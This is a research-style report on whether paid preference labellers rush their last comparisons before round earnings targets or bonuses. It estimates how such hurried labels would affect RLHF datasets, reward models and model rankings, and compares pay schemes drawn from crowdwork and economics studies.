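*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, did find a decline. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two of the students also began to give the same label many times in a row, which can be a sign of labeling without paying attention.

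Haste doesn't seem to explain the decline in agreement. The students' median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they sped up most while agreement was stable, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. The later batches coincided with university deadlines, and the students spread that work over more days. Three labellers are too few to establish the cause, but both this study and the Mechanical Turk data suggest that fast labels aren't necessarily careless.

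No study has measured whether preference labels made close to a target are worse, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that labellers under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They expect preferences to drift within a session. If they do, a researcher would have to distinguish any change near $10 from drift that had already begun.

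### One word short of a goal

The best evidence that people behave differently just short of a goal comes from a word game. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students one minute to make words from seven letters, and repeated this for seven rounds. They told some students to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words a round, and gave a third group the same goal plus $2 each time they reached it. Afterwards the students marked their own work, believing that nobody could trace it to them.

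In rounds where students had made exactly eight valid words, those with no goal falsely claimed nine in 15% of cases (4 of 27), those with a goal in 34% (10 of 29), and those with a paid goal in 48% (16 of 33). Careless counting should produce mistakes in both directions, but students with goals, unlike those without, overstated their results more often than they understated them.

The unpaid goal is the most like an earnings target, since labellers get no bonus for reaching $10. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest two reasons why being close to a goal matters. A small lie is easier to justify than a big one, and missing a goal narrowly hurts more than missing it by a lot. Both could apply to a labeller with one comparison left, who might click without reading and justify it as only one label.

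But the effect on labelling is likely to be much smaller than the jump from 15% to 48%. The students' minute was over, so they could reach nine words only by lying, whereas a labeller who is 50 cents short can work for a few more minutes. Someone else had also set the students' goals, and Schweitzer and colleagues caution that people may treat their own goals differently. Even with money at stake, 70% of the students never overstated a result.

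Repeated goals may be worse than single ones. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2016) describes a 2014 experiment in which Welsh and Ordóñez found that a series of difficult goals raised effort at first but gradually wore people down and made them more likely to behave unethically. That would matter more for someone who struggles every night to reach a large sum than for someone who wants $10 and can earn it in 40 short comparisons.

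### Patent examiners on quota day

Quotas have led professionals to make hurried decisions that leaned strongly in one direction. US patent examiners must complete a set amount of work every two weeks. In *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, Frakes and Wasserman (2024) found that from 2008 to 2010 senior examiners finished about 42% of their first reviews on the last day of the period. They immediately approved 5% of those applications, compared with 23% of those they reviewed on other days.

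Rejecting an application was the safer way to save time, because an approval is final, while an applicant can respond to a rejection and the examiner then looks again. An examiner in a hurry could therefore reject now, meet the quota and examine the application properly later. That seems to be what happened. The examiners eventually approved 74% of the applications from the last day and 78% of the others, and the final decisions in both groups matched those of the European Patent Office about equally often. But the last-day applications took longer, with an average of 333 days between first review and final decision instead of 252.

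Frakes and Wasserman found some sign that examiners left the hardest applications until last, which might explain the pattern, but the pattern hardly changed when they accounted for the number and length of the claims in each application. A reform in 2011 supports their view that the deadline was responsible. The patent office began to reward examiners for taking fewer days on average, which discouraged them from waiting until the end of the fortnight. The share of reviews finished on the last day fell to 21%, and the immediate approval rate became 18% both on the last day and on other days.

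A labeller's decision has no second round, so a hurried choice stays in the data unless the developer collects other labels for the same pair. Some projects do offer an equivalent of the quick rejection. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people could mark two responses as "about the same", which avoids choosing between them and is hard to fault. If labellers near a target used such an option to save time, the responses would look more evenly matched in the data than they are.

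The examiners had a fixed deadline and their careers to think about. A labeller who wants to earn $10 in an evening doesn't have a career at stake, and has a deadline only if they must stop at a certain time. Someone who wants $10 before collecting a child at six is more like the examiners, and so is someone working toward a milestone bonus that expires at midnight.

### More work near a reward

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng found evidence for the goal gradient in a task that resembles preference labelling, in which people rated songs on a website in return for gift certificates. According to Chicago Booth, members received a $25 certificate for every 51 songs they rated. They rated more songs as they approached the first certificate, fewer just after they got it, and more again as they approached the second. They were also less likely to quit a session when they were close to the reward.

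This pattern predicts that a labeller who has earned $9.50 will keep working, which agrees with the evidence that targets often keep people at work. But it describes how much people rated, and they could have rated that much whether or not they listened properly to the songs.

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, provides some evidence on quality. It awards badges to users who edit a set number of posts, such as 80 or 500. Wang, Chen and Hassan (2018), in *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?*, analysed 3.9 million edits to answers. Users made far more edits than usual on the day they earned a badge. On days when users made unusually many edits, the edits tended to be smaller and other people were more likely to undo them. A quarter of badge winners made no more edits after their first badge.

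People undid only about 0.4% of all edits, so most of the rushed ones must have been acceptable or gone unnoticed. The editors could also choose small, easy corrections, whereas many labellers have to take the next pair in the queue. *One size does not fit all*, another study of Stack Overflow, found that badges motivate some types of user more than others.

Most labellers with a target probably read as carefully near it as they did before, while a minority likely skim the last comparison or two when they don't expect anyone to check. This judgement is based on students, examiners and volunteers, and a study of labellers could easily overturn it.

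### What a hurried preference label looks like

A labeller who hasn't read both responses still has to choose one. In practice it is easier to go by something visible at a glance than to choose at random, which is what Liu and colleagues assume the labeller does. The labeller could go by which response comes first, which is longer or which has tidy headings and bullet points.

The difference determines whether hurrying causes random label noise or systematic distortion. Let p be the share of careful labels that favour the longer response, h the share of labels that are hurried, and s the share of hurried labels that favour the longer response. The share in the data is then

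$$p' = (1-h)\,p + h\,s$$

Suppose careful labellers prefer the longer response 40% of the time, and a quarter of the labels made just before a target are hurried. If hurried labellers choose at random, s is 0.5 and the longer response wins 42.5% of those labels. If they always pick the longer response, s is 1 and it wins 55%. A shared shortcut can therefore reverse the majority, whereas random choices only pull the result towards an even split. Collecting more such labels averages out the random choices but doesn't remove the shortcut's effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same distinction for strained labellers.

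The effect of a shortcut also depends on how the project presents the responses.

| What the hurried labeller does | Effect on the data |
|---|---|
| Picks the first response, and the order is random | Random noise |
| Picks the first response, and one model always comes first | Favours that model |
| Picks the longer response | Favours length |
| Picks the response with more headings and lists | Favours formatting |
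| Asks a chatbot which response is better | Adds the chatbot's biases |

A developer can make a preference for the first response harmless by shuffling the order. Shuffling doesn't correct a preference based on length or formatting, because these stay the same wherever the response appears.

Labellers who paste the two responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict could also distort the data in a consistent direction, because they may pass on the usual biases of AI judges. The known cases of workers using AI on Mercor and Mechanical Turk don't show whether people do it more often when they are close to an earnings target. They could just as easily use it throughout a session.

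Shortcuts probably matter most when the two responses are about equally good. If one response is obviously wrong, a glance may be enough to reject it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a label can be a strong signal of what someone wants, a weak one, or no signal at all if the person has no preference. In that last case, even a minor feature such as length can decide the choice.

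In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They favoured the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Because the slight preferences were so unstable, replacing one with a coin flip loses little information, but using a rule such as "pick the longer one" adds a bias that the careful label might not have had.

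### A test on existing records

A company with payment records could look for hurried labels without running an experiment. It would need to know who made each label and when, how much that person had earned in the session, which response they chose, and the length and position of both responses. It could then compare a worker's labels just before a round total with the same worker's other labels:

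$$q_{ij} = a_i + b\,N_{ij} + g(t_{ij}) + c\,L_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here q is a measure of care for worker i's label j, such as whether the worker chose the longer response. The worker's usual level of q is a. N is 1 for the last two labels before a round total and 0 otherwise, t is the time worked so far, L is the length of the material, and e is everything else. The function g allows care to rise or fall over the session. The number of interest is b, the change in q near a round total.

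The records need to include more than one rate of pay, because at a constant 25 cents a label the company can't tell whether a worker is aiming for $10 or for 40 labels.

The company should then repeat the calculation with placebo totals that nobody is likely to aim for, such as $9.30. At 25 cents a label, a worker passes $9.30 on the 38th label, so the comparison uses labels 37 and 38 instead of 39 and 40. Workers should be almost equally tired for both pairs. If quality falls as much before $9.30 as before $10, the target isn't the cause. Trying $7.30, $8.30, $11.30 and so on would show how much b varies by chance.

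People may also hurry their last labels before stopping, whatever their reason for stopping. If more sessions end at $10 than at other sums, labels just before $10 will then look worse on average even if the target has no effect on care. The company can check this by comparing the final two labels of sessions that ended at $10 with the final two of the same worker's sessions that ended at $9.25 or $10.75. It can also check whether care falls after $10 on evenings when the worker continued past it.

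Time per label is the easiest measure of care to collect, but workers can speed up without becoming less accurate. Liu and colleagues propose showing some pairs to the same person twice. In their model, the chance that the two labels match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where η is the share of labels the person makes carefully and δ reflects how often a careful person's choice changes anyway. In the three-day repeat test, people favoured the same response 68% of the time overall. If all those labels were careful, 1 − δ is 0.36. Hurrying a quarter of the labels would lower the match rate only to 63.5%. The second showing should come when the worker is far from any round total, so that it gives a careful answer to compare with.

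Labels chosen by coin flip would be much harder to detect than labels chosen by a shortcut. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall from 68% to 63.5% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,700 repeated pairs near the target and as many elsewhere. If hurried labellers instead always chose the longer response, and careful ones chose it half the time, the share of labels favouring the longer response would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and the company would need only about 240 labels in each group to detect it.

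Those figures assume that everyone near $10 has a target. If only one labeller in ten does, the company would need roughly 25,000 labels in each group to detect the shortcut and 170,000 repeated pairs to detect the coin flips. It could reduce these numbers by first finding workers who often stop at round totals and then examining their labels from other sessions. If it used the same sessions for both steps, it might select a worker because of an evening that was unusual by chance.

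Outsiders will struggle to run this test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify labellers, and usually omit time on task, breaks and workload. Anthropic's public dataset has no labeller identifiers. PRISM and Community Alignment do, but PRISM's participants had a fixed six conversations to complete and Community Alignment's labellers earned an hourly rate, so neither group had an open-ended piece-rate total to aim for. Abdulmumin and colleagues released a timestamp for every label, but the labels are three students' judgements of sentiment, not preferences between AI outputs. None of these datasets includes a running total of piece-rate earnings, so the test probably has to start with a platform that pays labellers by the task.

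## How much of the error would reach the model or the evaluation

Without such a test, any estimate must combine assumed numbers with experiments in which researchers deliberately damaged preference labels. On fairly generous assumptions, hurrying near an earnings target would lower a whole dataset's accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. The experiments tested far more damage than that, but some ways of organising the work could make the effect of hurrying several times larger.

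### Random errors shrink every margin

Suppose careful labellers prefer model A's answers to model B's with probability P, and a share s of all labels are coin flips. The share of labels favouring A is then

$$P' = (1-s)P + \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P' - \frac{1}{2} = (1-s)\left(P - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If one label in ten is a coin flip, a 70% preference for model A becomes 68%, and a 51% preference becomes 50.9%. Every margin shrinks by a tenth, but the same model stays ahead. The developer needs about 23% more labels to detect the same preference as reliably.

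Most experiments on label error reverse labels instead of replacing them with coin flips. Reversing a label does twice as much damage, since a coin flip matches the careful answer half the time. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives a formula in which a label with probability ε of being reversed keeps 1 − 2ε of its margin. Reversing 10% of labels is therefore equivalent to replacing 20% with coin flips.

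The models are certain to stay in the right order only if s is the same for all comparisons. Suppose model A beats a reference model 60% of the time and model B beats it 58% of the time. If 30% of A's labels are coin flips and none of B's are, A's measured win rate drops to 57% and B appears better. This could happen if labellers guess more often on long pairs and A writes long answers, or if a company tests A in a week when it is offering a milestone bonus. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) names distraction as one cause of wrong labels and assumes that the chance of an error depends on the content of the pair.

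Even when s is the same everywhere, random errors can reorder models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports an early experiment that replaced 10% of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones and followed three models. One rose from 39th to 34th, one fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the votes, so a few hundred random votes were enough to move two of them past close neighbours.

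### A worked example

Suppose each session has 50 comparisons, and labellers choose the better answer (the one most people would prefer after reading both) 75% of the time. Suppose also that targeters hurry through the last five comparisons of every session, and their accuracy on those drops to 60%. If 11% of labellers are targeters, matching the 11 extra people out of 99 in the 2010 experiment, then 1.1% of all labels are hurried. Accuracy on those labels is 15 percentage points lower, so overall accuracy falls by 0.011 × 15, or about 0.17 percentage points.

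| Labellers who hurry | Hurried labels | Fall in accuracy | Fall if hurried labels are pure guesses | Rise in the longer answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.1% | 0.17 points | 0.28 points | 0.22 points |
| 33% | 3.3% | 0.50 points | 0.83 points | 0.66 points |
| Everyone | 10% | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

The first row is probably already too high, since perhaps at most one labeller in ten stops because of a target, and most of those probably don't hurry. With two hurried comparisons per session instead of five, accuracy falls by 0.07 points. Accuracy would fall more in short sessions, by about 0.4 points if five comparisons out of 20 were hurried.

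The last column assumes that labellers pick the longer answer 60% of the time when they are careful and 80% when they hurry. With 11% targeters, the longer answer's overall share rises from 60% to about 60.2%. Collecting more labels reduces chance error but doesn't remove this shift. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, chance typically moves the share by about 1.5 points, which would hide the shift. At around 50,000 comparisons the shift is as large as the chance error, and in bigger datasets it exceeds the chance error.

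### Ordinary disagreement and close rankings

A loss of 0.17 points would be too small to notice amid the ordinary disagreement between labellers. If every pair had a 75% majority, the loss would lower the rate at which two labellers agree only from 62.5% to 62.3%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people on Prolific to judge pairs from Anthropic's public preference dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original labellers 63% of the time.

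Estimates of the error already in that dataset are larger still. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are wrong, although some of these must reflect honest differences in taste. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a more practical test, in which reversing the 25% of labels that conflicted with a reward model led to a better language model. Workers who hurry near an income target would add very little to errors on this scale.

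The best models are harder to rank because the gaps between them are so small. On 22 November 2026, the top model on the leaderboard of Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, was 7 points ahead of the second, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 51% of their contests. The 6th and 10th models were 3 points apart. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena's voters see the models' names only after voting. The voters are unpaid, so this report uses Arena only as a reference point for paid evaluations with similarly close results.

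Random errors at the level of the first row would shrink the 7-point lead to about 6.95 points. The preference for longer answers could have a larger effect. If one model always wrote the longer answer, it would gain 0.22 percentage points, or about 1.5 points on Arena's scale. That is enough to swap some neighbours between 6th and 10th place but not the top two. If the model's answer were longer only 60% of the time, it would gain about 0.3 points on Arena's scale. *AudioJudge* (2025) offers some support for this reasoning. It found that AI models that judge speech preferred longer responses, but that the ranking barely changed because the preference didn't favour particular models.

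Sample size is a bigger problem for an evaluator who cares about such small gaps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 51% win rate, a company needs about 19,000 comparisons between the two models. 凤凰网 treats even the 7-point lead as close, given the confidence intervals.

### Models trained on reversed labels

Luo and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels in a set of 19,852 comparisons, then fine-tuned a small language model on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). A reward model compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were equally good. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a similar experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each study also tested a method designed to cope with bad labels.

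| Labels reversed | DPO, Luo and colleagues | Their corrected method | DPO, *TUR-DPO* | Its corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 56.2% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 55.9% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 42.1% | 51.3% |

The smallest of these error rates is about 30 times the rate in the worked example. In that example, hurried labels are 60% accurate instead of 75%, as they would be if 60% of them were coin flips. With 11% of labellers targeting, 0.66% of all labels would be coin flips, which is equivalent to reversing 0.33% of them. If the loss grows in proportion to the error rate, Luo and colleagues' DPO model would lose about 0.14 points of win rate, which is less than the difference of about a point between repeated training runs. Even if a third of labellers guessed at random on their last five comparisons, the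 loss would be about 0.7 points.

The proportional loss is an assumption, since none of these experiments used such a low rate. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which introduces another correction method, tests rates as low as 5%.

Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to labels that conflict with the predictions of the model being trained. In their tests, models trained with either this method or the one from *PLC-DPO* on labels after some had been reversed beat models trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed, presumably because the original labels contained errors too. But they would not be much use for finding hurried labels. Luo and colleagues' method flagged about 30% of the reversed labels and 11% to 13% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only 1% of labels were wrong, about one flag in 40 would be correct.

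A single label is often not enough to determine whether the person was careless, however good the method. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be sound or reversed, and the true gap between the two scores is d, the best possible guess about which it is will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), or 27% for a gap of 1.

### What accuracy hides in a reward model

Shen, Sharma and Qin concluded in 2024 that reward models tolerate random reversals of up to about 30% to 40% of labels, but Wu's later experiments show why that was too reassuring. Wu trained two reward models on about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset with different shares of the labels reversed. When 10% were reversed, accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 points, which a developer would probably not notice.

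Other measures changed more. Reversing about 16% of labels for the smaller model, and 33% for the larger one, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. With 10% reversed, the smaller model ranked the answers in 11% of pairs differently from the version trained with no labels reversed. Wu also used the models trained on partly reversed labels to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. When half the labels were reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, yet the reward model's scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

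Random label noise also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% of them reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. Errors unrelated to length can still make a model favour longer answers, because they weaken the evidence of quality and the model then relies more on surface features. At the error rates in the worked example, this effect should be tiny.

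Errors did the most harm when Wu concentrated them on close pairs. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. Guessing on a close pair may still lose little information, because a labeller who guesses gets half of the close pairs right. Wu reversed every label in the group, which trains the model on the opposite of what people preferred. A labeller who always picks the longer answer could produce errors more like Wu's if the shorter answer tends to be slightly better.

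### Errors that point one way

Training can amplify a moderate bias in the labels until the model shows it almost every time. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, added signatures with women's or men's names to pairs of answers and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured the women's names. A typical annotator would choose the answer with a woman's name about 73% of the time if the two were otherwise equal. The model signed with a woman's name half the time before training and 96% of the time after DPO.

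The theory behind DPO explains how this can happen. If labels favour some feature by an amount c in log-odds, a fully trained model multiplies its odds of producing that feature by

$$e^{c/\beta}$$

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. In the worked example with 11% targeters, raising the longer answer's share from 60% to 60.2% makes c about 0.009. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by about 10%, which would take a feature from half of the model's answers to about 52%. A lean of 0.2 points in the labels could therefore become a lean of around 2 points in the model.

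Real training runs usually stop well short of that. Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the annotators chose it about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened one model's answers by 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and another's by 68, from around 300. If the added length is proportional to the labels' lean towards longer answers, the hurried labels in the worked example would add less than one token. The annotators favoured headings and lists about as strongly as length, yet DPO barely changed how often the models used them.

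Datasets also differ in how much they favour longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the preferred answers in its data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that training strongly amplifies even a slight bias toward length.

Ferrara and colleagues show that a model can learn only the average bias across labellers, because its training data doesn't identify who made each label. If one labeller in ten favours longer answers when hurried and the rest don't, the model can learn only about a tenth of that person's bias. If some hurried labellers pick long answers and others pick short ones, much of the effect cancels out.

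Corrections for random errors don't fix errors that follow a pattern. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulations where they knew the true preferences and reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. They measured how far the direction of the learned preferences was from the truth, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Ordinary DPO scored 0.38 with random reversals and 0.59 when the reversals followed an irrelevant feature. Their corrected method scored 0.38 and 0.57, so it barely improved the direction in either case, though it recovered the strength of the preferences better.

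A consistent error can be harmless if it is unrelated to the content of the answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings from a seven-step scale and had them learn the boundaries between the steps as well. Shifting every rating by one step hardly affected the results, because the learned boundaries shifted too. This adjustment would not correct a bias towards longer answers, because that bias depends on the answers themselves.

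A developer who suspects a bias towards long answers can correct for it. Ferrara and colleagues' method, which estimates the bias while training the model, removed about half of the lengthening on MultiPref. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) describes another method that targets known biases. But the developer can't tell from the labels alone whether people chose long answers because they were better or because they were long, and so has to decide how much length to allow. Too strong a correction can also create a new problem. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an older length correction at its published strength, the answers fell sharply to 138 tokens and the model used more formatting instead.

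### Where a small effect could matter

In a small expert dataset, one person can do much of the labelling. If one labeller in ten is a targeter, a project with five labellers has about a 41% chance of including at least one. If a single targeter does a fifth of the work and hurries a tenth of it, 2% of the project's labels are hurried. Experts are less likely to rush for another $10, but errors in their labels may have a wider effect if the labels are used to calibrate AI judges. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were longer but no safer, and hurried labels could add to that bias.

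A close evaluation can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched several public datasets for the votes that most affected the rankings. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model came first. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. A labeller who guesses between a strong model and a weak one will pick the weak one half the time, producing votes like these.

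With 11% targeters, about 630 of those votes would be hurried, but they wouldn't necessarily change the winner. Huang and colleagues picked the two most influential votes in the dataset, whereas random errors mostly offset each other. The winner was much harder to change in MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to carefully chosen questions. Changing it required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, and only about 37 would be hurried at the same rate.

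If everyone saw the comparisons in the same order, the hurried labels in the worked example would all fall on the last five pairs, where accuracy would drop by 1.65 percentage points instead of 0.17. Always showing one model's answer first could also bias the results. If hurried labellers picked the first answer 80% of the time and careful ones picked it half the time, that model's win rate would rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or 2.3 points on Arena's scale.

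A milestone bonus could do the most damage, because it gives all workers the same target. If a bonus for 50 comparisons made everyone hurry the last five, a tenth of all labels would be hurried, as in the bottom row of the table. A model that always wrote the longer answer would then gain 2 percentage points, or about 14 points on Arena's scale, which is twice the top model's lead. In practice, some people would stay careful and others would never get near the bonus. A bonus for 500 comparisons would also do much less harm, since five hurried labels would be only 1% of the total. But if the bonus came at 50 and everyone saw the same pairs in the same order, nearly every label on the last five pairs could be hurried, and hiring more labellers on the same terms wouldn't help.

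## Pay schedules that change when people stop

A developer can create, move or remove a point at which workers tend to stop by changing only the pay schedule, keeping average pay per label the same. The experiments on this used photographs, surveys and essays, mostly on Mechanical Turk, so they give only indirect evidence of how preference labellers would respond.

### The unit of pay, round sums and running totals

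The unit of pay determines where a worker can stop without leaving some work unpaid. A labeller who earns 25 cents a label can stop after any of them. If the developer instead pays $2.50 for each set of ten, someone who stops after 25 labels isn't paid for the last five, so most people will stop after 10, 20, 30 or 40. In the running example, where the nth label takes n cents' worth of effort, a labeller with no target does 25 labels at 25 cents each. Paid by the set, the same person does only 20, because the third set takes $2.55 worth of effort and pays $2.50. Large units can therefore produce bunching among people who have no earnings target.

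The unit a developer pays for also matters. For *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) hired 356 Mechanical Turk workers to look at graphs of stars' brightness and mark dips that a passing planet might have caused. They paid some workers per graph, some per minute and some per dip marked, at rates that gave all three groups around $5 an hour. Pay per dip led workers to mark 1.9 dips per graph, compared with about 1.4 in the other groups. The researchers had added artificial dips to some of the graphs so they could check the answers. Under pay per dip, 64% of marks were correct, compared with 66% under pay per graph and 71% under pay per minute. Paying for a particular answer produced more of that answer, so a developer who paid extra for a written explanation of every strong preference would probably collect too many strong preferences.

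Avoiding round totals only shifts the point at which labellers stop. In the running example, a labeller who wants $10 stops after 40 labels at 25 cents each and after 36 at 28 cents. Giving each labeller a different rate would spread any hurried labels over different pairs, which would help if everyone saw the pairs in the same order. But workers would soon find out that their rates differed. In a pilot for the planet study, the three groups' average earnings ranged from $4.80 to $11 an hour, and within days workers were comparing their pay on forums and asking why some of them found the job so lucrative.

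Paying by the length of each pair is a fairer way to spread out the points at which workers stop. Everyone gets the same money for the same pair, workers' totals pass $10 at different points if the order is random, and short pairs no longer pay more per minute. But skimming long pairs becomes the quickest way to earn money.

Labellers can see from a running total how far they are from a target, but few seem to stop because of one. Mao and colleagues kept each worker's earnings on screen and asked people why they had stopped. Only six of 317 classified answers gave a target of time or money as the reason. One of the six wrote, "I decided that $2.00 was enough for a single task". The most common reason, given in 67 answers, was doubt about the quality of their own work, often because they feared it would be rejected. Another 63 people had reached the study's limit of one hour or 200 graphs.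 People don't always know why they stopped, and a worker could have left this job with $2 and gone on to another. Still, 2% is below the 5–10% of labellers estimated from the other studies, even though these workers could see their total.

Horton and Chilton also showed workers their total every time they could quit, so we can't tell from either study what would happen if the total were hidden. Hiding it would probably make little difference at a constant rate, since a worker who wants $10 at 25 cents a label can count to 40. Hiding it would also keep workers from noticing a pay cut. A developer could instead show the total on a separate page, where workers can look it up but don't see it after every label.

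### Higher pay and quotas

Raising the rate is the simplest way to keep people working, but it doesn't seem to make them more careful. Mason and Watts published the best-known experiment on this in 2009. As The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* describes it, they shuffled traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart and paid people to put them back in order. They assigned each person to one of three rates of pay without saying so. People who were paid more did more work but were no more accurate, and those who were bad at the job handed in more bad work. According to Horton and Chilton, people given high pay and easy pictures completed an average of more than 90 of the 100 tasks allowed, so many presumably stopped only because they had reached the limit.

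Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, suggest that the better-paid workers in Mason and Watts's study may have seen no reason to take extra care because they did not feel well paid. When asked afterwards what the job should have paid, workers who had received more named higher sums.

Mason and Watts also compared piece rates with a quota, under which people were paid only after finishing a bundle of tasks. Mao and colleagues report that workers put in more effort and completed more tasks under the quota than under the piece rate. A quota on labelling would therefore probably keep people working until they reached it, whether or not they had an income target of their own. It would also give everyone the same last few labels to finish, much as the patent examiners all had the same last day.

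The findings on accuracy carry over less easily to preference labels. Mason and Watts had people order pictures and find words in a jumble of letters, and *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* notes that an employer can easily check such answers. Preference labels are harder to check, because the answer of someone who skims two essays and picks the longer one looks as good as any other.

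### Payment after every ten tasks

In *Pay It Backward*, Ikeda and Bernstein (2016) report the fullest test of bulk payment. They recruited 300 people in Japan to install a phone app for 20 days. Three to five times a day, when someone entered an area with poor reception, the app invited them to fill in a survey about it. The survey took two or three minutes, and the invitation expired after five minutes. One group received 50 yen (about 40 cents) for each survey. Another received 500 yen after every ten, and nothing for a set still unfinished when the study ended.

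People paid per survey answered 49% of the invitations, and people paid in bulk answered 57%. Ikeda and Bernstein adjusted for age, income, phone use and other differences, and found that bulk payment multiplied the odds of a response by 1.36. Two other groups earned credit towards their phone bills instead of cash, and their response rates were 45% when paid per survey and 53% when paid in bulk. One participant said the clear milestones made them want to keep going until the next one.

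The groups differed in what they saw as well as in how they were paid. People paid per survey saw their earnings grow on the screen, while people paid in bulk saw a card fill up with stamps. Some of the effect may come from the card, which a developer could use without holding back any money.

Quality was about the same in both groups. Ikeda and Bernstein checked people's answers about their location against their phones' GPS records and found that 89.2% were correct with pay per survey and 88.6% with bulk payment. Response times averaged 50 seconds in one group and 47 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant.

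These averages are weak evidence about accuracy on the last task before payment. Ikeda and Bernstein checked the answers of only 20 people per group, which leaves a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points on the difference. If everyone paid in bulk had got the tenth survey of each set wrong, the group's accuracy would have fallen by nine points, barely more than that margin, so the study could not have detected a more plausible amount of hurrying. Anyone with the original data could look for it by comparing the tenth survey in each set with the first nine.

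Participants could answer only when the app contacted them, so they couldn't do 40 surveys in an evening and log off. Ikeda and Bernstein's study therefore measured how willing people were to respond to a request, rather than when they chose to end a session. They suggest repeating it on an ordinary platform, where workers can do one task after another.

People paid in bulk earned nothing for surveys in an unfinished set, so their pay rose less than their work did. With the median of 87 invitations, a person paid per survey would have answered about 43 and earned 2,130 yen, while a person paid in bulk would have answered about 50. If people paid in bulk ended the study with an average of 4.5 surveys in an unfinished set, they were paid for about 45, or roughly 2,255 yen. By this rough calculation, they did 16% more work for 6% more money.

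### Milestone bonuses

A milestone bonus encourages people to continue, but those who stop early keep their basic pay. Difallah, Catasta and colleagues (2014), in *Scaling-Up the Crowd*, compared several ways of dividing the same bonus budget on Mechanical Turk. The bonus could be the same for every task, start high and fall, start low and rise, arrive at random, or come in larger sums at set milestones. A bar at the top of the screen showed workers their bonuses. The three jobs were matching product names, identifying butterflies and searching for customer service phone numbers. Each batch had 50 workers and either 20 or 50 tasks.

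In all three jobs, more workers finished the whole batch with milestone bonuses than with any other scheme. Equal bonuses did poorly at retaining workers. Falling bonuses worked fairly well in the butterfly job, which took some learning at the start, while rising bonuses did worst in both the butterfly job and the product-name job.

Difallah and colleagues then ran a separate job in which three workers corrected each of ten English essays, and they repeated each version of the job five times. All workers in the milestone version earned 20 cents an essay, plus 20 cents after the third, 40 cents after the sixth and 80 cents after the tenth. These batches finished 33% faster on average than batches that paid 20 cents an essay with no bonus. A flat 34 cents an essay was faster still because it attracted more workers, but it used the whole bonus budget of $4.20, while the milestone version used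 an average of $2.44.

The milestone version was cheaper partly because people who left early missed the later bonuses. Both schemes paid $3.40 for correcting all ten essays, but someone who stopped after five earned $1.20 with milestones and $1.70 at the flat rate.

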